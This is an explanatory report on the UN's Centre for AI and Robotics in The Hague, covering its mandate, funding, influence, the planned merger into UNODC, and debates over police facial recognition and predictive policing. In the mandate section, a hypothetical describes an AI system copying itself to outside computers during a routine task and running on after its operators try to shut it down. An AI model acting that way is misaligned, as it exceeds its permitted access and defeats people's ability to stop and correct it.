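# Assessments and criticisms of the UNICRI Centre for AI and Robotics

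## The Centre and who has assessed it

The Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics is a small United Nations office in The Hague. It belongs to the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI), a research and training body headquartered in Turin. The Centre studies how criminals and terrorists may use artificial intelligence (AI), and it advises and trains police forces, courts and prison services that want to use AI. Its head is Irakli Beridze, who also launched the UN's first programme on AI and robotics, according to Global Initiative's short biography, *Irakli Beridze*.

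Discussion of the Centre and similar work focuses on how much influence an office of its size can have, whether its work with the police protects or endangers civil liberties, and how its focus on crime relates to the risks of advanced AI. Few outside critics name the Centre, so a reader has to check who is making each assessment and what it is about.

### From programme to Centre

UNICRI began in Rome in 1968, long before it took up AI, as the United Nations Social Defence Research Institute. Three years earlier, the UN Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) had called for more work on crime prevention. UNICRI's present statute is ECOSOC's *Statute of the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute* (1989).

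UNICRI has given two dates for the start of its AI programme. UNICRI (2017) gave 2014 in the notice announcing the Centre's founding, but UNICRI's *Centre on Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* gives early 2015, the more usual date. The first events had as much to do with weapons as with crime. UNICRI's list of early activities includes General Assembly events in October 2015 and October 2016, sessions at two conferences of Chemical Weapons Convention member states, and a training course on AI for journalists.

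On 29 September 2016 Cindy Smith, then UNICRI's director, announced that the institute was opening the UN system's first centre on AI and robotics. Smith and the Dutch ambassador Johan van der Werff signed the host country agreement on 7 September 2017. The Centre formally launched on 10 July 2019 at the Peace Palace in The Hague, where guests also discussed its work since 2017, as UNICRI (2019) reported. This is why some accounts say the Centre opened in 2017 and others say 2019. UNICRI now uses 2017.

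### What the Centre may do

The Centre's stated purpose has narrowed. At first UNICRI wanted to improve understanding of the risks and benefits of AI in general, mainly among policy makers. Its concerns were wide-ranging and included the possibility that automation would cause unemployment, leading to mass migration and more crime. IBTimes UK's *Robots and artificial intelligence could destabilise the world, warns UN research institute*, published before the Centre opened, is typical of that period. The present mandate, as given in UNICRI's *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2026), is to address the opportunities and challenges of AI "from the perspective of crime prevention, criminal justice and the rule of law". The Centre now chiefly serves national authorities in the criminal justice system.

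Among the challenges, UNICRI distinguishes technologies "misused by malicious actors" from technologies "misapplied by legitimate actors". Misuse is deliberate harm done with AI, as when a fraudster clones a voice to extract money from a victim's family. Misapplication is harm that arises when a legitimate body uses AI without proper safeguards, as when a police force arrests someone on an unchecked face match. Writers on advanced AI also worry about loss of control, in which an AI system causes harm by acting in ways that nobody directed and that people cannot readily stop. For example, a system might copy itself to outside computers during a routine task and keep running after its operators try to shut it down. Such a case does not clearly fit either of UNICRI's categories, although its list of concerns includes "unforeseen outcomes such as from the autonomous use of force".

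The Centre has the same modest powers as its parent, UNICRI. UNICRI's summary of its statute lists research, training, technical cooperation and support for policymaking. The Dutch government's host-country page, NL Host Nation's *United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute*, states that UNICRI's mandate is to "assist" governments and other organisations in forming and carrying out better policies. The Centre can therefore publish studies, run courses, bring officials and companies together and give advice, but it cannot make rules, inspect a police force or impose a sanction on one that ignores its recommendations.

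The Centre's principles, checklists and training are therefore voluntary guidance that no authority is legally bound to follow. A police force that finds a product fails a UNICRI checklist can still buy it without breaking any UN rule.

The main lines of work are these:

- With the international police organisation INTERPOL and with European Union money, the Centre made the Toolkit for Responsible AI Innovation in Law Enforcement (the AI Toolkit), a collection of practical resources that, according to GFCE's *The United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI)*, applies to all uses of AI systems at every stage of their life.
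- Through AI for Safer Children, an initiative with the interior ministry of the United Arab Emirates, it trains investigators to use AI against the sexual exploitation and abuse of children.
- It promotes policy frameworks for the use of facial recognition.
- It studies how criminals and terrorist groups may exploit AI, including through deepfakes, which are fabricated or altered recordings of real people.
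- It looks at how AI can serve counter-terrorism, particularly where terrorists use the internet and social media.
- It trains judges, among them members of the Qatari judiciary, who took a course in The Hague in October 2025, as UNICRI records.
- It examines what the public thinks of police AI, and in April 2026 UNICRI announced a report on transparency and public trust.

Facial recognition and predictive policing are two of the technologies that come up most often in arguments about this work. Facial recognition software compares a face image with stored images. Police can use it after an event (investigative search), for example to check a frame from a shop's camera against custody photographs, or live in a public place (real-time use), for example to check every passer-by at a station against a watch list. Predictive policing uses data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit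 it. UNICRI once gave an example, suggesting that AI could analyse threat data and past records and "create hypotheses for commission of future criminal or terrorist acts". The Centre's current list of priorities does not mention forecasting of this kind.

The Centre sits under UNICRI's director, who sits under a Board of Trustees. According to UNICRI's *Governing Body*, the Board sets policy, approves the work programme and the budget proposal, evaluates the institute's activities and reports to ECOSOC through the UN's Commission on Crime Prevention and Criminal Justice. It has seats for seven elected members, who serve in a personal capacity for up to two terms of five years. The UN Secretary-General nominates them, the Commission selects them and ECOSOC endorses the choice. Four more members serve ex officio: the director, and representatives of the Secretary-General, the UN Development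 Programme and Italy, the institute's host. The Netherlands, which hosts the Centre, has no ex officio seat. The director and the Board are responsible for the whole institute, and the Centre has no separate board in this structure.

### What a judgement is about

People who assess this field may be judging the Centre by name, UNICRI as a whole, or police AI in general without considering either body. These are easy to confuse, and confusing them can make the Centre look better or worse than the evidence warrants.

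Little criticism addresses the Centre directly, and a narrow web search found none. A lack of criticism is a poor guide to quality, since a small office that issues only voluntary guidance may escape notice.

Criticism of UNICRI as a whole applies to the Centre only where it concerns something the two share. They share a director, a board and a dependence on voluntary contributions, so a finding about any of these probably applies to both. A finding about UNICRI's courses may not apply to the Centre at all. In UNICRI's *Briefing by the Acting Director* (2025), for instance, Leif Villadsen told ECOSOC that the institute had trained almost 6,000 practitioners in 112 activities over two years. The subjects ranged from counter-terrorism and asset recovery to cybersecurity. Villadsen gave no separate figure for the Centre, so the total doesn't show how many people the Centre trained or what it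 taught them.

Criticism of police AI applies to the Centre only by inference. Privacy International, a campaign group, warned at an event during the 61st session of the UN Human Rights Council that risk models used in counter-terrorism can turn ordinary people into suspects without solid grounds. The Centre does work on AI in counter-terrorism, but to criticise it on this basis, one would have to show that it recommends such models, teaches officers to use them, or makes them easier to buy while safeguards are still missing. A defender could accept the same warning and argue that police forces will buy these systems anyway and should have guidance when they do.

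In the 2025 resolution *United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute*, ECOSOC's member states praise the institute's "valued and integral role" in the UN system, but the text contains nothing about the Centre.

### Who is judging, and from where

The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) can examine files and accounts that no outsider sees, and it has little to gain from either a kind or a harsh verdict. It has audited UNICRI at least twice. *Audit of the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute* (2015) gave a rating of "partially satisfactory". An audit of programme management, issued on 6 December 2024, made six recommendations that OIOS classed as important and none that it classed as critical. This is some reassurance about how UNICRI runs its projects, but hardly any evidence on whether the Centre's advice about facial recognition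 is sound, because an audit of programme management is not designed to test that.

The UN's reformers are concerned instead with reducing duplication across the system at a time when money is short, and they consider UNICRI as one entity among more than a hundred. The United Nations' *Shifting Paradigms* (2025) sets out a plan to integrate it into the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, though the Secretary-General acknowledged in the United Nations' *UN80 Initiative Progress Report* (2026) that the direction of the whole reform now lies with member states. The plan to merge UNICRI does not by itself show what the reformers think of its work. The stated reason is to embed UNICRI's expertise in a global network while preserving its research independence.

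The UN's human-rights experts are better sources on what police and security technology does to people. Special rapporteurs are independent specialists who report to the UN on a given subject, and they hear from governments as well as from people who say governments have wronged them. Oostrom-Kwok reports in *How AI is reshaping counter-terrorism and why human oversight matters* that Ben Saul, the rapporteur who covers counter-terrorism, holds that facial recognition, biometric systems and digital surveillance bring new risks when agencies use them without proper safeguards. A rapporteur's job is to look for violations, so this emphasis is to be expected. Saul's point is about the technology, and the Centre would say much the same. In an article for UKTN (2025), the Centre listed bias and "surveillance abuse" among the most serious risks of AI.

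Civil-liberties groups know individual cases, often because they have fought them in court. Eleven member organisations of the International Network of Civil Liberties Organizations, including groups from Kenya, India, Argentina, Hungary and Ireland, contributed to INCLO (2025), a joint submission to a UN call for evidence on AI in counter-terrorism. This range is valuable because a centre that trains police around the world will encounter legal systems with very different protections. These groups are also campaigners, so they collect cases in which something went wrong and have less reason to collect those in which a police force followed good advice without incident.

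Scholars of AI governance are better placed than any of these to compare the Centre with other institutions and to ask which AI risks a crime-centred mandate leaves out. But they usually have to rely on what the Centre publishes, which gives them little evidence of what happens in training sessions or in a police force six months later. Not every academic is an outsider, either. UNICRI has named the "Centre for Future Intelligence" among its collaborators, and in February 2017 it held a workshop at the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies.

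The people who mention the Centre by name are mostly its partners, hosts and guests, and they praise it. The technology executive Joanna Shields, speaking for its fifth anniversary, called its progress in advancing responsible AI "phenomenal". At the 2019 launch Saskia Bruines, deputy mayor of The Hague, was "particularly proud" to host it and hoped that more UN-related organisations would follow. The city helps to pay for the Centre and has an interest in its own reputation as a city of peace, justice and security. The HSD Foundation, a local security network, welcomed the Centre as a contribution to that reputation in *UNICRI Establishes the first United Nations Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2017). The European Council of Police Unions (CESP), which organised a course with the Centre in Bucharest in October 2025, describes the course as "high-impact" in *UNICRI Training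 AI for Safer Children*.

The praise may still be accurate. Partners have attended the courses, which the critics generally have not, so they can judge whether the teaching was competent and whether officers came. They are less able to judge whether the officers then used AI more carefully, and they have good reason to be polite. ECOSOC's praise also comes, to some degree, from an interested party, since Italy, which hosts UNICRI and has a seat on its Board, supported the resolution (UNICRI, 2025).

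An independent evaluation could settle part of this by following a sample of police forces from their training to their later decisions. Two web searches, which did not cover scholarly databases, found no published independent evaluation of the Centre. UNICRI has its own Monitoring and Evaluation Unit, whose duties include "independent evaluations", according to UNEG's *United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute*. The unit reports directly to UNICRI's director. The Board of Trustees also evaluates the institute's work, and its members include the current Acting Director and Bettina Tucci Bartsiotas, who was director when the Centre launched at the Peace Palace.

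## Its influence relative to its size

People who call the Centre influential may be referring to its output, uptake or outcomes. Output is what the Centre makes, such as reports, courses and an online platform. Uptake is other bodies' use of this work, as when a police force adopts the AI Toolkit or pilots guidance on facial recognition. Outcomes are changes in practice, law or crime that would not have happened without the Centre.

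Output, uptake and outcomes each require different evidence. Anyone can count output from UNICRI's website. Showing uptake requires evidence from users, such as a purchasing policy that cites a checklist or a log of how often officers open a tool. Outcomes are much harder to measure, because police forces change for many reasons at once. A researcher would have to compare forces that took the Centre's training with similar forces that did not, and see whether the trained forces, for example, identified more abused children or made fewer arrests based on incorrect face matches. Most of what UNICRI and its partners publish about the Centre concerns output, with a few figures for uptake.

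### How big it is

UNICRI is one of the smaller UN research and training bodies. The United Nations compared these bodies' spending in its September 2025 report on UN80, the reform programme it had begun that March. The report contains two sets of figures for 2023 because a drafting note, in which someone tells a colleague that another UN data set gives different values, was left in the published version.

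| Body | Published table ($ million) | Drafting note ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations University (UNU) | 117.8 | 81.4 |
| UN Institute for Training and Research (UNITAR) | 43.3 | 49.5 |
| UN System Staff College | 22.6 | 19.6 |
| UN Institute for Disarmament Research | 12.5 | 10.0 |
| UNICRI | 11.9 | 11.8 |
| UN Research Institute for Social Development | 2.4 | 3.4 |

UNICRI's spending was probably close to $11.9 million, since the two sources' figures for it barely differ, although their figures for UNU differ by $36 million. That is about 6% of the six bodies' combined spending in the published table, and roughly 0.02% of the over $60 billion of programmes and support that the whole UN system delivered that year.

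These figures are for the whole institute. Neither the UN80 report nor Villadsen's 2025 briefing to ECOSOC gives a budget or a headcount for the Centre. The Centre must have spent less than $11.9 million in 2023, since UNICRI also runs master's degrees and programmes on terrorism, organised crime and prisons. Without the Centre's budget and headcount, nobody can work out how much it achieves per dollar or per member of staff, so a claim that it has great influence for its size is an impression.

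UNICRI produces a respectable amount of work for an institute of its size. In the two years before June 2025, it published more than 30 reports, on subjects as varied as critical minerals, "green prisons" and child exploitation material made with AI. Its 112 training activities reached an average of about 53 people each.

### AI for Safer Children as a test case

The Centre's programme with the interior ministry of the United Arab Emirates is a good case for examining its influence because it has a clear purpose and some figures. According to GFCE, the programme combines specialised training with an online platform for law enforcement, the AI for Safer Children Global Hub. CESP, the police unions' council that co-organised the Bucharest course, says the Hub offers more than 100 AI tools and free training, and engages more than 1,200 investigators from 123 countries.

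A detective may seize a hard drive that holds far more images than anyone could look through. The Hub's output is the entry listing tools that can sort such material or help to identify a victim, and the course that explains how to use them. Uptake begins when the detective's unit runs one of those tools on the drive. The outcome, if there is one, is that police find a child they would otherwise have found later or never.

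The 100 tools are a measure of output, and the 1,200 investigators are a weak measure of uptake, because "engaging" could mean anything from opening an account to using the Hub every week. The investigators are also spread across many countries, with an average of about ten in each. In a large country, ten people could all work in one specialist unit. That might be exactly the right unit to reach, but they could hardly change how a national police force works.

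UNICRI lists training courses in Riga for officers from Latvia and Estonia in May 2024, in the Philippines that August, in Argentina in June 2025, in Bucharest that October, and for Madagascar and 16 other countries in May 2026. The Bucharest course lasted two days and drew officers from a dozen places, including Spain, Albania and Lithuania. It covered deepfake detection, the identification of victims and suspects, and data analysis, with joint sessions on ethical use. Two days is enough to show officers that a tool exists and what can go wrong with it, but whether their forces then buy the tool and use it with care depends on budgets, laws and superiors whom the Centre did not train.

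Neither UNICRI's list nor CESP's account includes results such as the number of victims identified, the hours of viewing saved or the cases brought to court. Some of these omissions are reasonable, because police keep these investigations confidential and it is hard to isolate the Hub's contribution to a rescue that may involve several agencies and tools. But a force could report how long it took to process a seized device before and after the training without revealing anything about a case, and the Centre could publish how many of the 1,200 investigators used the Hub in the past month. No independent measurement of AI for Safer Children has come to light, so for now the programme provides good evidence of the Centre's reach but little evidence of its effect.

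### Who pays

UNICRI receives no share of the dues that member states must pay to the UN. Villadsen called it "exclusively voluntary funded" in the ECOSOC briefing. Voluntary funding is mainly either core, which an institution may spend as it thinks best, or earmarked, which it may spend only on a project the donor has specified. Core voluntary funding makes up less than 15% of contributions across the UN system, according to the United Nations. UNICRI's briefing does not give this split for the institute, but the Emirati interior ministry backs AI for Safer Children and the EU backs the AI Toolkit, two of the Centre's best-known programmes.

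Earmarking affects an office's priorities even when donors do nothing improper. The office proposes several projects, donors pick the ones they like, and the office hires people to carry those out. When the money runs out, the staff need another project, so they propose something a donor seems to want. Over several years the office becomes expert in the subjects that attract money. Work that no donor asks for, such as returning to a police force two years after a course to see what the officers do differently, tends not to happen. This may partly explain why outcome evidence is so scarce.

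António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has made much the same complaint about the UN system as a whole. He told member states in the UN progress report of May 2026 that "funding choices shape institutional behaviour" and can make UN bodies compete with one another. The head of UNITAR noted that the funding environment had become "increasingly competitive and earmarked", according to UNITAR's *Report of the Sixty-Seventh Session of the Board of Trustees* (2026).

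The Centre's funding also raises concerns about its independence, and these differ by donor. The Emirati interior ministry runs police forces, whose use of AI the Centre hopes to improve. The Centre would probably find it awkward to publish a critical study of Emirati police technology while the ministry was paying for one of its main programmes. The EU writes its own rules on police AI and has an interest in guidance that fits them. Dutch support comes partly from The Hague, which has its own reputation to promote. The Centre has also had money from Disney and OpenAI. OpenAI sells AI systems, so it benefits if public bodies learn to use such systems with confidence rather than do without them.

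These are conflicts of interest, but they do not show that any donor has changed a course or a report. Published criticism of the donors' role is as hard to find as criticism of the Centre itself. The objection is still worth taking seriously, because donors can influence the Centre's work without interfering, by choosing which subjects to fund. Protecting children from sexual abuse is among the least controversial police uses of AI, and an interior ministry that supports it gains a reputation for responsible technology whatever its officers do elsewhere.

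One reply is that small UN institutes have no other way to fund themselves. Member states created UNICRI and praise it but give it no guaranteed income, and an institute that refused every donor with an interest in its subject would have to close. Having several donors also helps, since the Centre could survive the loss of one. This is a good answer to people who think the Centre should refuse the money, but a weaker one to those who ask how much each donor gives and on what terms, because the Centre could publish that information and keep its donors.

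### Auditors, scorecards and a resolution

OIOS initially rated UNICRI's management of its operations "partially satisfactory" in audit 2015/146. It made eight recommendations, all of which it classed as important rather than critical. The OIOS website now lists seven of the eight as implemented, but the summary on the same page still describes seven as in progress, probably because nobody updated the text.

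The audit dates from 2015, when UNICRI's AI programme had barely begun. UNICRI announced the Centre in September 2016, so the rating is not evidence for or against the Centre's work. The rating also reflects the parent institute's managers and procedures of a decade ago, so the 2024 audit of programme management is a better guide to how UNICRI runs projects now.

A more recent scorecard comes from UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality, which rates other UN bodies on how they build gender equality into their work. In *UN-SWAP 2.0 Performance 2024* (2025), UNICRI met or exceeded the requirements for 8 of the 14 indicators that applied to it. It missed the requirements outright on only one, the reporting of gender-related results. This finding is narrow and concerns the whole institute, but it fits the wider picture of a body that reports its activities more readily than their effects.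 UNICRI is not unusual in this, since only 30% of UN bodies have a framework that links their resources to results, according to the United Nations progress report.

In its June 2025 resolution, ECOSOC "recognizes" that UNICRI's work fits the UN's development goals, "encourages" it to keep using evidence and data, "notes" its efforts to meet its priorities and "appeals" to member states for voluntary support. The Council's vice-president, Lok Bahadur Thapa, drafted the text from informal consultations among states, a process that produces wording no state opposes. The resolution contains no figures for UNICRI's achievements. ECOSOC adopted its first resolution on UNICRI's work in June 2023, 55 years after the institute's founding. According to UNICRI, Italy's mission to the UN facilitated that one too.

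The resolution does show that UNICRI has diplomatic goodwill and a host country willing to work on its behalf. An institute without either might not survive a reform. The appeal for money shows the limits of this goodwill, because member states were praising an institute they had chosen not to fund from the regular budget.

### The plan to merge UNICRI

The same resolution encouraged UNICRI to start preparing its strategy for 2027–2030. Three months later, Guterres proposed integrating the institute into the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), the much larger agency that helps states carry out the UN treaties on drugs, organised crime and corruption.

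One argument for the merger is that the UN's training and research bodies are fragmented. The UN describes them as working in parallel, with overlapping functions, high costs and "financial vulnerabilities". UNICRI and UNODC both train police and prosecutors, and both seek money from governments that care about crime. The merger could also increase uptake of the Centre's work. UNODC delivers more than 70% of its technical assistance in the field, according to CND Blog, which reports on the UN's drug commission. If the Centre offered its courses through UNODC's field staff, those staff would remain in the country after the trainers left.

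However, UNODC is itself in financial trouble. CND Blog reports that UNODC's 2026–2027 budget projects a 21.3% fall in income and a 14.2% fall in spending compared with the previous two years. General-purpose funding, which could support research no donor has requested, comes to just $9.2 million. In *Wind of change* (2026), Ian Tennant, who writes on the UN's crime bodies for the Global Initiative, treats the change of executive director as a chance for renewal but also describes an agency "grappling with the effects of budget cuts". A new director could easily give a small AI unit low priority. Joining UNODC would not free the Centre from earmarked funding either.

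The other objection is that a merger could weaken UNICRI's independence. UNICRI is an autonomous institute with its own Board, and after a merger its researchers would work inside UNODC, which depends on the cooperation of the governments they study. Guterres has promised to preserve their research independence, but the passages on UNICRI in the September 2025 and May 2026 reports do not explain how, and they do not mention the Centre or its office in The Hague. The promise would mean more if UNICRI kept control over what it publishes and had a budget that UNODC's managers could not redirect.

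Merging UNICRI would probably bring modest savings. As a rough comparison, the merger of UNITAR and the Staff College will cut their combined staff by 26% to 153 and save $5.5 million to $7 million, against one-time costs of $7 million to $9 million, according to Arete News' *U.N. training merger to cut staffing by 26% under UN80 reforms* (2026). Those savings equal 8–11% of the roughly $66 million the two bodies spent in 2023. The same share of UNICRI's spending would be a little over $1 million. Because UNICRI relies on voluntary contributions, the saving would not directly reduce what any state owes the UN. Merging UNICRI makes more sense as a way to simplify the UN system, or to give UNICRI's work a wider audience, than as a way to save money.

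It was unclear for a while whether the plan still stood, because the UN's news service left UNICRI out when it listed the training and research reforms in February 2026. The omission was probably administrative, since the UN's action plan of November 2025 had put UNICRI in a work package on drugs, crime and counter-terrorism, led by the heads of UNODC and the UN's counter-terrorism office, rather than in the package on training and research (UN, 2025). The progress report of May 2026 confirmed the plan, repeating that UNICRI "would be integrated into UNODC". Guterres expected the consolidation of training and research to go to the competent UN bodies for decision, but admitted that progress on structural changes had been "arduous". Member states had sent no formal suggestions.

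On 3 September 2026 the General Assembly approved one part of that consolidation, the merger of UNITAR and the Staff College from 1 January 2027 (UN News, *General Assembly backs creation of new UN learning institute under UN80 reforms*, 2026). A few searches found no corresponding decision on UNICRI, and the action plan's timetable ends in December 2026. The institute still operates under its own name. It presented a global study of crime at the UN Crime Congress in Abu Dhabi on 30 September (allAfrica, 2026) and is advertising a master's course that ends in November 2027.

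## The civil-liberties case against promoting police AI

A critic who cares about civil liberties may object to the Centre's work with police even if that work is competent and well attended. On this view, a UN body that teaches police to use AI responsibly is helping to spread technology it ought to be holding back. No critic seems to have published this case against the Centre in full, but UN human-rights experts and campaign groups have supplied most of its parts:

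1. Some police AI threatens rights in ways that safeguards cannot cure.
2. UN guidance on "responsible" use makes this AI more acceptable.
3. Voluntary guidance cannot restrain a police force that ignores it.
4. A UN body should therefore press for bans, or at least a moratorium, before it offers guidance.

The Centre's reply is that police already use these tools, often without common standards, and need help to use them properly.

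### What the critics have said

Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, came closest to criticising the Centre, though she did not mention UNICRI. Ní Aoláin (2023), in *Human rights implications of the development, use and transfer of new technologies*, told the Human Rights Council that UN programmes to help states use new counter-terrorism technology seemed to systematically underrate the risk of abuse. Her main example was a different UN programme, which gives states software for collecting data on air passengers. She recommended that all UN entities doing such work adopt rules for suspending help with high-risk technology, especially for states with a record of violations. This would include the Centre's work on counter-terrorism.

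Her successor, Ben Saul, launched a position paper on AI and counter-terrorism in October 2025. In a passage quoted by Just Security, Saul criticises the Security Council for urging states to use new technologies without enough regard for the risks, even in countries that lack independent judges. Starling Lab (2026), which gave evidence for the paper, quotes its warning that mass surveillance can lead to the "suppression" of activists, minorities and journalists. The UN Human Rights Council's *Protecting Human Rights while Using Artificial Intelligence to Counter Terrorism* (2026), a note for a debate on the paper, does not name UNICRI but adds that many of these systems remain unproven in real conditions and that their sellers may overstate the benefits.

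In *Toxic Surveillance* (2025), INCLO's civil-liberties groups "generally oppose" police use of facial recognition. If a country allows it, they want a specific law with strict limits, including a ban on using it on live or recorded video. Privacy International warns that counter-terrorism AI produces discriminatory results when it reflects biased data and lacks firm safeguards. Neither INCLO's submission nor Privacy International's key points mention UNICRI.

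Not all of these critics rule out effective safeguards. Ní Aoláin called for a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public spaces, including live facial recognition, until authorities could show that it met privacy standards and had no serious problems with accuracy or discrimination. Such a moratorium can be justified on the grounds that safeguards have not yet worked, without the stronger claim, needed for a permanent ban, that they cannot work.

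### The facial recognition framework

The Centre's most detailed answer is *A Policy Framework for Responsible Limits on Facial Recognition* (2022), which the World Economic Forum wrote with UNICRI, INTERPOL and the Netherlands Police. Two of its lead authors worked at the Centre. The partners met weekly from January 2021 to October 2022 and consulted 64 people from companies, governments, universities and civil society, though only ten organisations and experts commented on the draft principles. The named contributors include a UN human-rights officer and staff of Amazon and IDEMIA, which sells facial recognition, but none of the eleven groups behind INCLO's submission.

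The framework has nine principles:

- respect for human rights
- necessary and proportionate use
- human oversight and accountability
- good system performance
- reduction of error and bias
- lawful sources of images
- the integrity of images and their data
- skilled staff
- transparency

Some of the principles prohibit police from using facial recognition to infer someone's ethnicity, emotions or opinions, or for "predictive analysis". They also prohibit police from searching databases of images taken from the internet without a legal basis.

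The framework is mainly about investigative search and describes how the Dutch police do it. An examiner who knows nothing about the case checks the image, runs the search and compares the candidates by eye. If the examiner finds a possible match, two more experts compare the faces independently. When they disagree, the more cautious conclusion stands. Even a confirmed match is only a lead, which detectives must corroborate.

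This procedure addresses the real danger of wrongful arrest. INCLO describes the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested for stealing a watch. Facial recognition software had ranked him only ninth among the possible matches, but an analyst decided that his picture was the most similar. A second algorithm returned 243 candidates, none of them Williams, and a search of an FBI database returned nobody. One human check did not prevent the mistake, but two independent reviewers might well have done so.

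For real-time use, the framework calls for extra safeguards and approval by an independent authority. If there is no time to get that approval, senior officers may approve the use themselves but must inform the authority within 24 hours. The framework also allows police, in exceptional cases, to act on a live match before an expert has checked it, for instance to prevent an imminent attack. The partners acknowledge that this greatly increases the risks.

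A police force can check its own practice with the framework's questionnaire. For each question, it records that it complies, that it does not and why, or what it could do to improve. It may answer that it does not comply and cannot take action. The partners recommend publishing the results, but forces do not have to.

In 2022, six agencies from Brazil, France, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Sweden had four months to test the framework by completing the questionnaire and commenting on it. The partners found that procedures differed greatly between agencies and that training was inconsistent, which supports the Centre's claim that police need standards. They also wrote in their foreword that the framework works in practice. The pilot gives that claim little support, because the partners tested whether police found the document usable but did not ask the agencies for feedback on their overall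 compliance or measure whether the framework prevented wrongful arrests.

### What safeguards can do about a crowd

Live facial recognition is the best example to support the claim that some risks cannot be fixed. In a hypothetical case with simple numbers, police scan the faces of 100,000 people at a large event, 10 of whom are on a watch list. The software detects 90% of the people on the list and falsely matches 0.1% of everyone else.

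The police get about 9 correct alerts and 100 false ones (0.1% of 99,990 innocent people). Only about 8% of the alerts are correct, even though the software wrongly flags just one innocent person in a thousand. This happens because almost everyone in the crowd is innocent.

Software with a false-match rate of 0.01% would cut the false alerts to about 10. Police could get a similar result by requiring a closer match for an alert, but they would then miss more wanted people. Expert review would remove many of the remaining errors if the experts had time to do it before the person walked away. The framework also limits officers to verifying a flagged person's identity and making further checks, so an innocent person might have to show identification but should not be jailed.

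Testing for bias matters too, because an average error rate can hide large differences between groups. INCLO and the World Economic Forum emphasise different results from the same 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). INCLO reports that some algorithms were up to 100 times more likely to falsely identify Asian and African American people than white men. The Forum also notes that other algorithms had "undetectable" racial differences. Both can be true, since NIST tested many products. A force that chose its software carefully could avoid the worst of the bias, although INCLO adds that lab tests do not reflect all the conditions of police work.

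Even with these measures, police still scan 99,990 people they had no reason to look for, and they would do so even if the software were perfect. If the event were a protest, some people might stay at home rather than have the police record their presence. Deleting the images promptly would reduce this harm, but only if people believed the police had done it. Limits on where, when and why police may scan do more, because they reduce the number of people affected.

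The claim that safeguards cannot fix the problem is therefore strong for routine scanning of public places but weak for investigative search, since a detective who compares one image from a robbery with custody photographs doesn't scan a crowd. Some searches fall in between. In one of the framework's examples, police suspect a known thief of robbing a museum and build a temporary database of every face in the museum's security footage to check whether the thief was there. INCLO's rule against using recorded video would forbid this, which would protect the other visitors' privacy but could make the thief harder to catch.

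### Predictive policing

Place-based predictive policing often divides a city into small areas and ranks them by expected crime for each shift, so commanders can decide where to send patrols. A bad forecast may bring too many police to a neighbourhood. Person-based systems estimate how likely someone is to commit a crime or become a victim of one, using information such as past arrests and known associates, and a bad estimate can make that person a suspect.

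Both can go wrong because police records depend on where police looked as well as where crime happened. Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offences a year. Police patrol the first lightly and detect 10, and patrol the second heavily and detect 30. Software trained on these arrests would forecast three times as much drug crime in the second district. Police would keep their patrols there, and next year's arrests would seem to confirm the forecast. Crimes that victims report, such as burglary, are less prone to this feedback because police do not have to be nearby to learn of them.

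*Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023), by the journalists Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu of The Markup, is one of the clearer tests of a place-based system. It compared 23,631 predictions that Geolitica's software made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, during 2018 with crimes later reported to the police. Fewer than 100 predictions, or under 0.5%, matched a reported crime of the predicted type.

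A low rate is partly to be expected, since few crimes happen in any one small area during a single shift. A fairer test would compare the software with officers' own guesses. A Plainfield police captain told the journalists that the force had hardly used the software, which weakens any argument that patrols had prevented the predicted crimes. The study is evidence that this product was of little use in one town, not that all forecasting fails, and it did not test person-based systems.

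The Centre's position on forecasting has been cautious but permissive. INTERPOL and UNICRI held the first of their global meetings on police AI in Singapore in 2018. Their first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics for Law Enforcement* (2019), listed forecasting where crimes would occur among the uses police were exploring. The AI Toolkit, first published in 2023, has five core principles: lawfulness, minimisation of harm, human autonomy, fairness and good governance. A force that applied them honestly would ask whether its arrest data was biased and might drop a product as a result, but the Toolkit leaves this judgement to the force that wants the product.

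Ní Aoláin went further, arguing that an AI assessment alone should never be the basis for reasonable suspicion because it gives only a probability. Chatham House's *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism* (2019) is more favourable to predictive AI, which it calls "not inherently wrong" in counter-terrorism, and sets out conditions for its legitimate use. However, these conditions are for liberal democracies, and the Centre also works with police from countries that are not liberal democracies.

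### Whether guidance makes police AI more acceptable

In their introduction, the partners described a 2021 report in which the UN's human-rights office repeated calls for a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public spaces. They nevertheless set conditions under which police could use the technology. A police chief who wanted live cameras could cite those conditions as evidence that a UN institute considered the cameras acceptable.

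The Centre also set out to encourage certain uses of facial recognition. In a 2022 presentation, *Responsible Limits on Facial Recognition*, Odhran McCarthy, a programme officer at the Centre, said the project aimed to "promote and ensure" safe and trustworthy use of the technology by police. McCarthy listed work on real-time use among the next steps. The questionnaire is also meant for agencies that do not yet have facial recognition but want it.

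Evidence from the pilot suggests the opposite. Five of the six agencies already used facial recognition, and the Brazilian Federal Police had run trials and expected to adopt it. These forces did not need the Centre's approval to start. No evidence has emerged that the framework led any force to buy a system or to decide against buying one. Researchers could look for such evidence in purchasing records and in parliamentary and city council debates.

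Ní Aoláin was partly concerned about who writes the rules. She warned the Security Council and its counter-terrorism staff against issuing narrow guidance, "even as soft law", because such guidance could undermine binding rules being discussed elsewhere. The same worry applies to a centre that approaches AI through crime, especially when it writes guidance with the police. In its favour, UNICRI has also worked with human-rights specialists. The United Nations' *Supporting the design of human rights compliant models* describes a project that builds on joint research by UNICRI, the UN human-rights office and the UN's counter-terrorism office.

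*Countering Terrorism Online with Artificial Intelligence*, which UNICRI wrote with the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre for agencies in South and South-East Asia, states that mentioning a tool does not mean endorsing it. This disclaimer has little effect, because a ministry looking for support can still point to the UN logo on the cover.

Public trust is another part of the Centre's answer. The pilot agencies considered transparency important but said they had little experience of it and lacked practical guidance. Under the framework, police should publish the name of their software, the number of searches, audit results and a record of complaints. UNICRI also addressed transparency in *Decoding Transparency*, the report it announced in April 2026.

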